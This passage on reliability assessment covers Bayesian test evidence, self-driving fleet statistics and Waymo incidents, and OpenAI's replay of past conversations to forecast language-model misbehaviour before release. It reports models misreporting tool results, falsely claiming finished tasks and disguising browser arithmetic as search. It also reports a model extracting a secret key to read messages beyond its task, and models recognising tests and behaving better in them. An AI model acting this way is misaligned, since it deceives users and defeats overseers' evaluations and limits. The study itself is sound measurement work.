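The choice of prior can greatly reduce how much failure-free testing an assessment requires. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for assessors who state how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. In one example, the assessor wants 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges, and assumes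 the worst within them, it takes between 39,000 and 47,000. The prior's smooth shape within the ranges, for which the assessor may have had no evidence, had reduced the testing by roughly nine-tenths.

If one demand fails, the totals rise to about 9,200 with the full prior and between 52,000 and 63,000 with the partial ones, assuming the repair changes nothing. With some partial priors, no amount of failure-free running can make up for a single failure. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of very high reliability will need partial priors that strongly influence the result, and that cases where the evidence justifies such priors still need to be found.

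### Tests that succeed together

These calculations also assume that tests are independent, which clustering can make false. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this assumption without having to know the correlation. Their model has two parameters, the chance x that a test fails and the chance λ that a failure follows a failure. (This λ is a probability, not the failure rate of the earlier formula.) The chance of n clean tests in a row is

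(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n−1)

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ = 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the chance of passing all n tests is 1 − x for any n. A system with a 10% failure rate then has a 90% chance of passing a million tests. This could happen if all the test cases are too easy, or if the program that checks the answers misses the failures.

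Even a slight doubt that tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure probability. The follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, gives an example in which a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated, the bound is 1 in 10.

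More clean tests can reduce confidence. A good system that fails once in 100,000 independent tests has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 of them, but almost no chance of passing a million. A system whose tests all repeat the first result has a 90% chance of passing either number. As the clean record grows, it becomes more likely that the tests are repeating one result, and in the worst case the assessor's confidence eventually falls towards zero. If the assessor has some belief that the system is faultless, confidence levels off instead, because a faultless system passes any number of tests. A few scattered failures among many successes can also help, since they show that the tests don't all repeat one result.

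Salako and Zhao state that their model can't represent periodic correlations, such as those from bad weather at certain times of year, because it links each test only to the one before. An assessor can use it to express a general suspicion that a spring trial was too easy, but not a specific one that December will be harder. Salako and Zhao leave models with time-dependent correlation to future work.

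### Requiring less of the software

Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidelines of the time that set no numerical requirement for the probability of software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate it with enough confidence. The guidelines relied instead on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient evidence for a rate of one in a billion.

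They prefer to design the surrounding system so that no program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, set 1 in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that could be assumed for safety-critical software. Bishop and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported even this figure for the software in the main protection system at the Sizewell B power station. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing after the plant was licensed supported it. By the usual calculation, 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, a number testers can simulate.

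The invoice company could do something similar with a small separate program that blocks payments that go to unfamiliar bank accounts or exceed the amount on the purchase order. If this program stops nine out of ten bad month-ends from causing a loss, the agent can fail at 10% of month-ends instead of 1% for the same risk. The company then needs 29 clean month-ends instead of 299. But it must also show that the blocking program still works when the agent fails. If both get the date from the same faulty calendar, they may fail together.

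## Self-driving cars and the conditions their mileage missed

A fleet of self-driving cars can build up failure-free operating time faster than most critical software because it drives day and night. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves.

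### RAND's calculation

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet must drive n miles without a death, where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

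Kalra and Paddock treat this as a lower limit, because real cars will sometimes have fatal crashes. They calculate that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles if the true difference is only 20%.

| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
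|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate no worse than the human one, if no failure occurs? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which for deaths would take 100 cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release, and recommended simulation, pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence arrives.

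### Which questions Waymo's mileage answers

Waymo has driven most of its miles carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that they had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

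An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that the cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo's record is enough to answer all three of RAND's questions about injuries. The rates imply about 180 injury crashes, more than the 96 needed for an estimate within 20%, and the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is far larger than the one in RAND's example. The record also shows that the cars have serious crashes less often than human drivers, but three such crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. That count is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance.

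Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles required if there are no deaths. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts, and the requirement rises to 435 million miles.

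The answer may still come much sooner than RAND's 500 years. If the cars' true fatality rate is a fifth of the human one, 578 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that their rate is lower. According to Waymo, the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week in March 2026. At that pace, it would reach 578 million about a year and a half after June.

Waymo's totals pool all its software releases, because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. Its data on human mileage are annual averages, so it cannot adjust the comparison for time of day or season. None of its five areas gets much snow. The total was 127 million miles at the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so Waymo drove more than half of the 271 million in the next nine months, which include one winter.

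### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. None caused a collision.

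By then the cars had driven well over 100 million miles, but only some of those miles could have included a stopped school bus, because American schools open about 180 days a year and their buses run for a few hours on each of those days. Waymo had opened its Austin service to the public in March 2025, with about three months of school left, and its Atlanta service in late June, during the summer holiday. But Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars safely encountered thousands of school buses every week across the country. The fault was therefore intermittent, but the 19 passes do not give a failure rate without a count of the school buses the cars encountered in Austin.

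Waymo changed the software in November. The district reported more illegal passes afterwards and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo declined. In December, the company filed a recall covering the software in 3,067 cars. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

The school district detected the problem. Waymo's safety figures could not have revealed it because they include only crashes, so a car that passed a stopped bus without hitting anyone added to the crash-free mileage. These miles did not meet Ladkin's condition that someone must detect and record every failure.

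The 19 passes in 13 weeks come to about 1.5 a week. If they occurred independently, a fleet a tenth of the size would have had about two in the same period, with a 15% chance of none. During the summer holiday, even a very large fleet would probably have had none. If the repair changed nothing, the chance of two school weeks without an illegal pass would be about 5%, so two clean weeks would be fair evidence of an improvement. Thanksgiving week and the Christmas holidays would not count towards the two weeks.

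### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained the stoppages three days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it may go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when the service was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

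The cars had therefore met dark traffic lights before, but not so many at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and one car in five asks for confirmation. If five cars a minute reach a single dark junction, the staff receive one request a minute and answer it immediately. If 200 cars a minute reach dark junctions across the city, 40 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 20. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting. Testing one car at one junction would not reveal this backlog, however often the testers repeated it.

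A larger fleet makes the problem worse, because twice as many cars send twice as many requests. The 7,000 crossings all happened during one city-wide power cut, so they count as only one test of that condition.

Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross intersections with fewer checks, and improve its emergency procedures. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, said it was investigating the incident. Waymo could also have rehearsed the event by sending its remote staff many simulated requests at once, much as Shopify rehearses its holiday peak. The rehearsal would have taken an afternoon, while waiting for another power cut on this scale could take years.

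### What more cars can and cannot add

RAND's figure of 12.5 years depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra said that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks, according to Gardner Web's *Years of Testing Needed to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. A fleet that size starting on 15 June would finish by the end of July, having driven the miles the formula requires without any winter driving and with few school buses on the road.

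More cars do help with situations that occur independently in different places and at different hours, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. If this happens once in a million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week encounters it about four times a week, and a fleet twice as large about eight times. Waymo similarly argues that, at its scale, many of the hard situations a human driver encounters in a lifetime come up regularly.

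The chance of observing an event that affects a whole city at once depends on how long a fleet drives there, regardless of its size. Suppose a power cut on the scale of San Francisco's happens in any one city once every five years on average. By the earlier formula for irregular events, a year of driving in one city has an 18% chance of including such a power cut, whether the fleet has ten cars or ten thousand. Driving for a year in five cities with independent power supplies raises the chance to 63%. An operator that wants to observe such events should therefore spread its cars over more cities, even if that leaves fewer in each.

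Driving in more cities helps less with events tied to the calendar, because cars in Phoenix and Atlanta reach December at the same time, just as Azure's servers all reached leap day together. It helps more when the climates differ. A city with heavy snow, for example, would expose the fleet to a condition that Waymo's five areas lack.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how far driving in one setting can count towards another. In its example, adverse situations make up 14% of the scenarios in the old setting and 9% in the new one, which supports 90% confidence that the move does not make the car less safe. At that level of confidence, a thousand failure-free scenarios in the old setting can replace about 120 in the new one. If the car has already completed 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, the thousand from the old setting raise the assessor's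 confidence from 84% to 90%, and further old-setting scenarios add very little. This ratio of about eight to one applies to a move towards easier conditions. In a move from summer to winter, the share of adverse situations would presumably rise, and it would be hard to defend the assumption that the car is no less safe in the new setting.

### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

If no affordable trial can prove a car safe for its whole life, an operator can make a smaller claim, renew it often and limit the number of cars in the meantime. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give this practice a mathematical form. It uses conservative Bayesian inference and, like Strigini and Povyakalo's calculation for month-ends, starts from the assessor's belief P that there is no dangerous fault. The lowest justified probability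 that a car will drive k times its past mishap-free distance without a mishap depends only on P and k:

| Future driving as a multiple of past driving (k) | Belief needed for 90% confidence | Belief needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 94% |
| 3 | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 99% |

A clean record provides much of the support for a claim that extends only slightly beyond it, but a claim that extends far beyond the record again depends almost entirely on the prior belief.

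In one of their examples, the assessor starts with an 80% belief and accepts at most a 10% chance of a mishap in the next stage. The table then allows three times as much driving as the cars have already completed:

| Month | Cars | Clean car-months by the end | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 car-months last 4.3 months. The first month has no earlier driving record to rely on, and its worst-case risk is 20%, twice the accepted limit, so it needs some other protection, such as a human driver ready to take over. The total chance of a mishap across all stages is also at most 20%, if the 80% belief is justified.

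The allowance is an amount of driving, so it runs out sooner if the fleet grows. When a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving increases with the square of time, and t years without a mishap support only (√(k + 1) − 1) × t more. For k = 3, one year without a mishap supports one more, compared with three for a fleet of constant size. Opening a second factory shortens the period further. In an example with k = 5, doubling production after five years cuts the period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

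Bishop and colleagues' argument requires the chance of a mishap to stay the same from trip to trip, so a software update breaks it unless the operator can show that the update did not make the car less safe. A single mishap removes all of the confidence. Because it is implausible that a car driving itself in ordinary traffic has no faults at all, they substitute an 80% belief that its accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres. This approximation holds for about the first 100 car-months, at 10,000 kilometres each, because a car that just meets the limit has only a 1% chance of an accident in that time.

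Future trips must also resemble past ones, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving. If the three months in the example are June, July and August, the nine cars may still drive until early January, even though schools were closed for most of the trial. This is because the calculation uses the number of car-months without accounting for the conditions the cars drove in.

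The operator can avoid the mistake by keeping a separate count for each condition that matters. If the cars have stopped correctly for 100 school buses, and the assessor is 80% sure that this part of the software has no fault, the method allows three times as many further encounters, or 300. If the cars have not met any school buses, it allows none. For the invoice agent, the same belief and three month-ends without an error would justify nine more. A trial that did not include a year-end would not justify any, so staff would have to check the agent's work at the first year-end.

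### Logs that omit the type of failure

Once a failure has occurred, the conclusions also depend on how much the log records about it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A detailed log distinguishes these two kinds of failure, while a low-fidelity log gives only their total.

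Until a failure occurs, an assessor needs the same number of correct decisions for 95% confidence whether the log records failure types or only the total. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the failure's type into account then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor with only the total would calculate. If the assessor cannot set a separate minimum rate for each type of failure, no number of correct decisions is enough.

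A good monitor might almost never miss a danger but still raise a few false alarms, so a recorded miss is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. A failure of unknown type is weaker evidence because it might have been a false alarm. Leaving out the type therefore makes the monitor look better, even when the assessor uses a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can correct for this by calculating the result for every possible combination of types and keeping the lowest. With two failures, for example, the assessor would calculate the result for zero, one and two misses.

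Even with a detailed log, someone still has to judge what counts as a failure. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, braking may not have been necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. The analysis assumes that these judgements are correct. It leaves out mislabelled failures, uncertain counts and missing information about driving conditions, so the thousandfold difference does not measure the effect of recording a winter road as dry or an illegal pass as a mile without a failure.

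The invoice company should likewise record whether each error was a payment the agent should have stopped or one it stopped without reason. If the log entry is only "one error in 20,000 invoices", the error could be that a supplier was paid a day late or that the money went to a fraudster.

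## OpenAI's replay of past traffic to predict a new model's behaviour

A company that keeps its old invoices can test how an agent handles December's work at any time of year by running it on last December's invoices. OpenAI does something similar before it releases a new language model. It takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often that reply is bad. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

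### How a replay works

The team first removes identifying details from recent conversations. It then picks user messages at random and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.

Next, the team runs an automated search through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour it has not seen before, and adds any it finds to its list of known ones. For each kind, it writes instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and then freezes the instructions. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader marks as bad. After release, the team applies the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

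A replay can use any day in the logs, unlike a copy of live traffic. But it covers only one reply per conversation, so it does not show how users respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

To replay an invoice, the company would restore the ledger to its state on the day the invoice arrived, give the agent the invoice and record what it does. As in shadow mode, the agent would never have to deal with the effects of its own earlier mistakes. Replaying invoices one at a time would also not reproduce the load of a busy day.

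### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with a file attached, so the results provide little evidence about work like processing invoices. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. Eleven involved prohibited content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved deceiving the user, for example by claiming to have finished a task. They also made forecasts for two earlier models for which OpenAI already had the real rates.

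The team compared the replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover nine kinds of prohibited content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). In the other 14, where the rate changed less, the replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

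A typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. Many of the rates had barely changed, so the old rate was already a good prediction for them. The replay was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

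| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Stating invented facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A forecast that assumes the old rate will continue can never warn of a change, so a replay is worth running in cases like the first row. But nobody knows before release which row a forecast belongs to.

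The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved its software and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published results use the April forecasts, which were made after the release. The March forecasts did not beat either the old rates or the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin.

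The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. GPT-5.4 did it 21 times as often as the replay had forecast. To find out why, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own March conversations, which makes it possible to split the error in two:

forecast / real rate = (replay of March traffic / real rate) × (replay of earlier traffic / replay of March traffic)

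If the replay were a perfect copy of the real service, the first ratio would be 1. The second ratio measures the effect of using older conversations. For calculator hacking, most of the error came from the first ratio. The team suspects that the replay generated its replies with different software from the real service, and reports that it has since fixed this. With a perfect copy, the largest error for any of the 20 kinds would have been a factor of about 2.5.

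Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that a replay can find new faults. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search found it when the team later used GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's conversations. Those conversations contained the questions that trigger the fault, though no examples of the fault itself. A replay of spring invoices can't reveal a year-end fault because the invoices don't contain the trigger.

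OpenAI has continued to use the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.5, and the replay showed no calculator hacking. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April, because it had changed the software too much since then. Checking a forecast requires the developer to keep the measuring method fixed until the results come in, which is hard to do while also improving it.

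### Recent traffic or a longer window

Williams and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing which conversations to replay. A long sampling window covers more kinds of use and is less sensitive to the season, but the most recent traffic may be more like what the new model will receive. They chose long windows and later concluded that recent traffic might have been better.

| Model in use | Dates of the sampled traffic | Days | Month-ends | Conversations |
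|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 97 | 3 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 28 | 1 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 52 | 2 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 15 | 0 | 700,000 |

Even the longest window covers little more than three months. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from traffic that included Christmas and New Year, and the team checked them against two weeks in March that did not include a month-end. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently at month-end, this check could not have detected the difference, however many conversations it included.

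The team changed its mind because of how much the rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next. The change of model mattered more only among the largest variations, those above the 75th percentile. If a rate can shift that much in a few weeks, a forecast from two-month-old conversations may be out of date before the model is released. Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions and other settings during these periods, so the traffic may not have caused all of the variation.

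Variation alone doesn't show that recent traffic is a better guide, though. If a rate drifts steadily in one direction, last month is the best guide to next month. If it rises and falls with the calendar, the previous December may be a better guide to this December than November is. Telling these patterns apart requires data from the same month in different years, which the team's data don't include. The team's preference for recent traffic is reasonable for forecasting an average over the next few weeks, which is what it measured, but doesn't apply to forecasting one particular date ten months away.

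Frequent releases shorten the window further. OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 23 April and 9 July 2026, so public conversations with GPT-5.5 could cover at most about 11 weeks of spring and early summer. To include a December, OpenAI would have needed conversations with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, in which the earlier replies come from a model two or three versions older.

OpenAI argues that developers can increase coverage by simulating more traffic, which takes more computing power instead of more staff time. This works for rare requests scattered through the logs, but simulating more conversations from May doesn't cover events that happen only in December.

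### What old traffic costs

The public WildChat dataset gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a replay loses when the traffic is old. It contains a million conversations with earlier ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Using conversations two to three years old therefore made the average error about 40% larger.

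The two datasets differ in more than age. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. So for ordinary chat, age alone probably causes a loss of less than 40%.

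Predictions from WildChat may be much less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll picked out the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool returned. By one measure, the prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. People in 2023 rarely gave a chatbot such work, so the old conversations contain few examples.

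WildChat gave worse forecasts than recent traffic, even though it includes every month of the year and the recent traffic did not. This is weak evidence against the value of seasonal coverage, because the team scored the forecasts on averages over a few weeks or months, which data from other seasons hardly helps to predict.

### Replaying last December

Last December's logs are only a year old and come from the right season. For the invoice agent, they include late bills, the closing of the accounts and invoices from suppliers who bill once a year. They do not reflect later changes, such as a supplier's new electronic format or a new tax rule.

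Suppose it is the end of November, and the company wants to know how the agent will do in December. It could replay last December, which is out of date, or this November, which is the wrong season. Replaying last November as well lets it combine the two:

forecast for December = last December's error rate × (this November's error rate / last November's error rate)

The ratio in brackets compares the same month in two years to estimate how much a year of changes has affected the agent's error rate. If the agent gets 2% of last December's invoices wrong, 0.5% of last November's and 0.8% of this November's, the forecast is 2% × 0.8/0.5 = 3.2%. This assumes that the year's changes affect December's error rate by the same factor as November's. The forecast is also imprecise because errors are few. With 5,000 invoices from each month and independent errors, its 95% interval runs from about 1.9%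 to 5.5%.

OpenAI could test the idea on ChatGPT by replaying conversations from December 2025 and November 2026 with the same model, then comparing the forecast from each month with the real rates in December 2026. OpenAI would need to have kept the old conversations, and Williams and colleagues mention that changes in privacy rules can affect which data are available.

Sampling by season also means oversampling rare regimes. Say the company handles 80,000 invoices a year, 1,600 of them at year-end, and has capacity to replay only 10,000. A random sample would include about 200 year-end invoices. If the agent handled them all correctly, its error rate on year-end invoices could still be as high as 1.5%. The company could instead replay all 1,600, which would lower this bound to 0.2%, and spread the other 8,400 over the rest of the year. It might take ordinary days from the past few weeks,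 since recent traffic matters most for them, and month-ends from the past twelve months. To estimate the error rate for the coming year, it would then weight each regime's error rate by that regime's expected share of the work, as in an operational profile.

For a fault in the agent's date logic, the bound is 95% rather than 0.2%, because clustering makes the 1,600 invoices count as a single year-end. Replay can lower this bound if the company has kept older records. Five clean year-ends bring it down to 45%, and 60 clean month-ends bring the month-end bound down to 5%. Gathering the same evidence in shadow mode would take five years. However, older records are less similar to future invoices.

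### Replaying an agent's tools

A chatbot's next reply depends mainly on the conversation, which the log contains in full, but an agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. One task can involve hundreds of calls that read or change files, databases and outside services, all of which have changed by the time of the replay. Connecting the new model to the live systems would be dangerous because it might leak data or delete files, which is the behaviour the test is meant to detect. Reusing the recorded tool results works only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one.

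Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' answers. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and improved the realism with four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical call gets an identical answer, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can actually run commands
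- a database of earlier calls and the answers to them
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the team showed a language-model judge the real ending of a task beside a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is no better than guessing.

That result is impressive, but it shows only that the simulated answers are plausible, not that they are correct. If a simulated bank accepts a payment that the real bank would refuse, nothing in the transcript looks wrong. The sample also included only tasks for which the team had the complete state of the code. An agent that sends emails or moves money leaves less information from which to reconstruct its environment.

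A replay of last year-end needs a copy of the company's ledger saved at the time, because read-only access in November shows only the ledger's state in November. A company that intends to replay year-ends should start saving the ledger, the list of open orders and the bank's responses on 31 December, even if it has no agent yet.

Simulated tools scored slightly lower in OpenAI's system cards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the judge picked the simulated ending 47.5% of the time. The figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A newer model judged the last two, so the drop may be due to a better judge rather than worse simulations.

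OpenAI also used these replays to forecast an increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It reports increases of similar size when it later monitored its employees' real use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, covered 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 34 actions of this severity, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from that of its customers, so these rates don't transfer directly to customers' use.

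Nubank, a Brazilian online bank, takes a simpler approach with its customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), it tests them in simulated conversations where the agent chooses its own tools, and tools that depend on stored data return invented answers in the right format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The bank uses the tests to screen out bad candidates but bases the final decision on results with real customers.

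### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A trial predicts later behaviour only if the system behaves the same way in both. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of some safety tests. Suppose a model recognises a share q of the test cases and behaves perfectly in those, but fails in a share e of the others. The test then shows a failure rate of

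(1 − q) × e

If e is 10%, the measured failure rate is 0.1% when the model recognises the test 99% of the time, and 9.5% when it recognises the test 5% of the time. A longer trial doesn't correct this, because every extra day has the same bias.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts as real use or tests. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It also classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The figure for replayed conversations was 5.1%, according to OpenAI, so replay added almost no signs of a test that the model could detect.

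The team also searched the model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being in a safety test, since a model may be able to spot a test when asked without otherwise thinking about it. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional safety tests, depending on the type of test. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

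Replay's advantage of resembling real use may be shrinking for agents. In the replay of Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after excluding every task in which either model showed such awareness, so recognising the test does not seem to explain its better result. However, a model could recognise a test without writing so. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's 42.6%, because the original work came from a mixture of models. It also found that Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring almost equally often in real and replayed work.

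Conventional tests are much easier for a model to recognise as tests. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in six artificial environments, the model mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Shadow mode, like a replay, has the advantage of using real invoices. But the invoice agent might notice that the payments it orders never leave the account, or that someone else has already booked each invoice. The company should check the agent's reasoning for any mention of this and report those cases separately.

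### Failures too rare to appear

Williams and colleagues state that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million. Its chance of appearing is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Finding new kinds of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring known ones. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. It assumed that it would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. If that is right and there were at most ten new kinds, the team could rule out with 95% confidence any that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. The main evidence that the search works is that it found calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

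For a service with hundreds of millions of users, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations could happen several times a day. The invoice agent handles 80,000 invoices a year, so it would take 125 years to reach 10 million. To estimate the rate of such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate afterwards.

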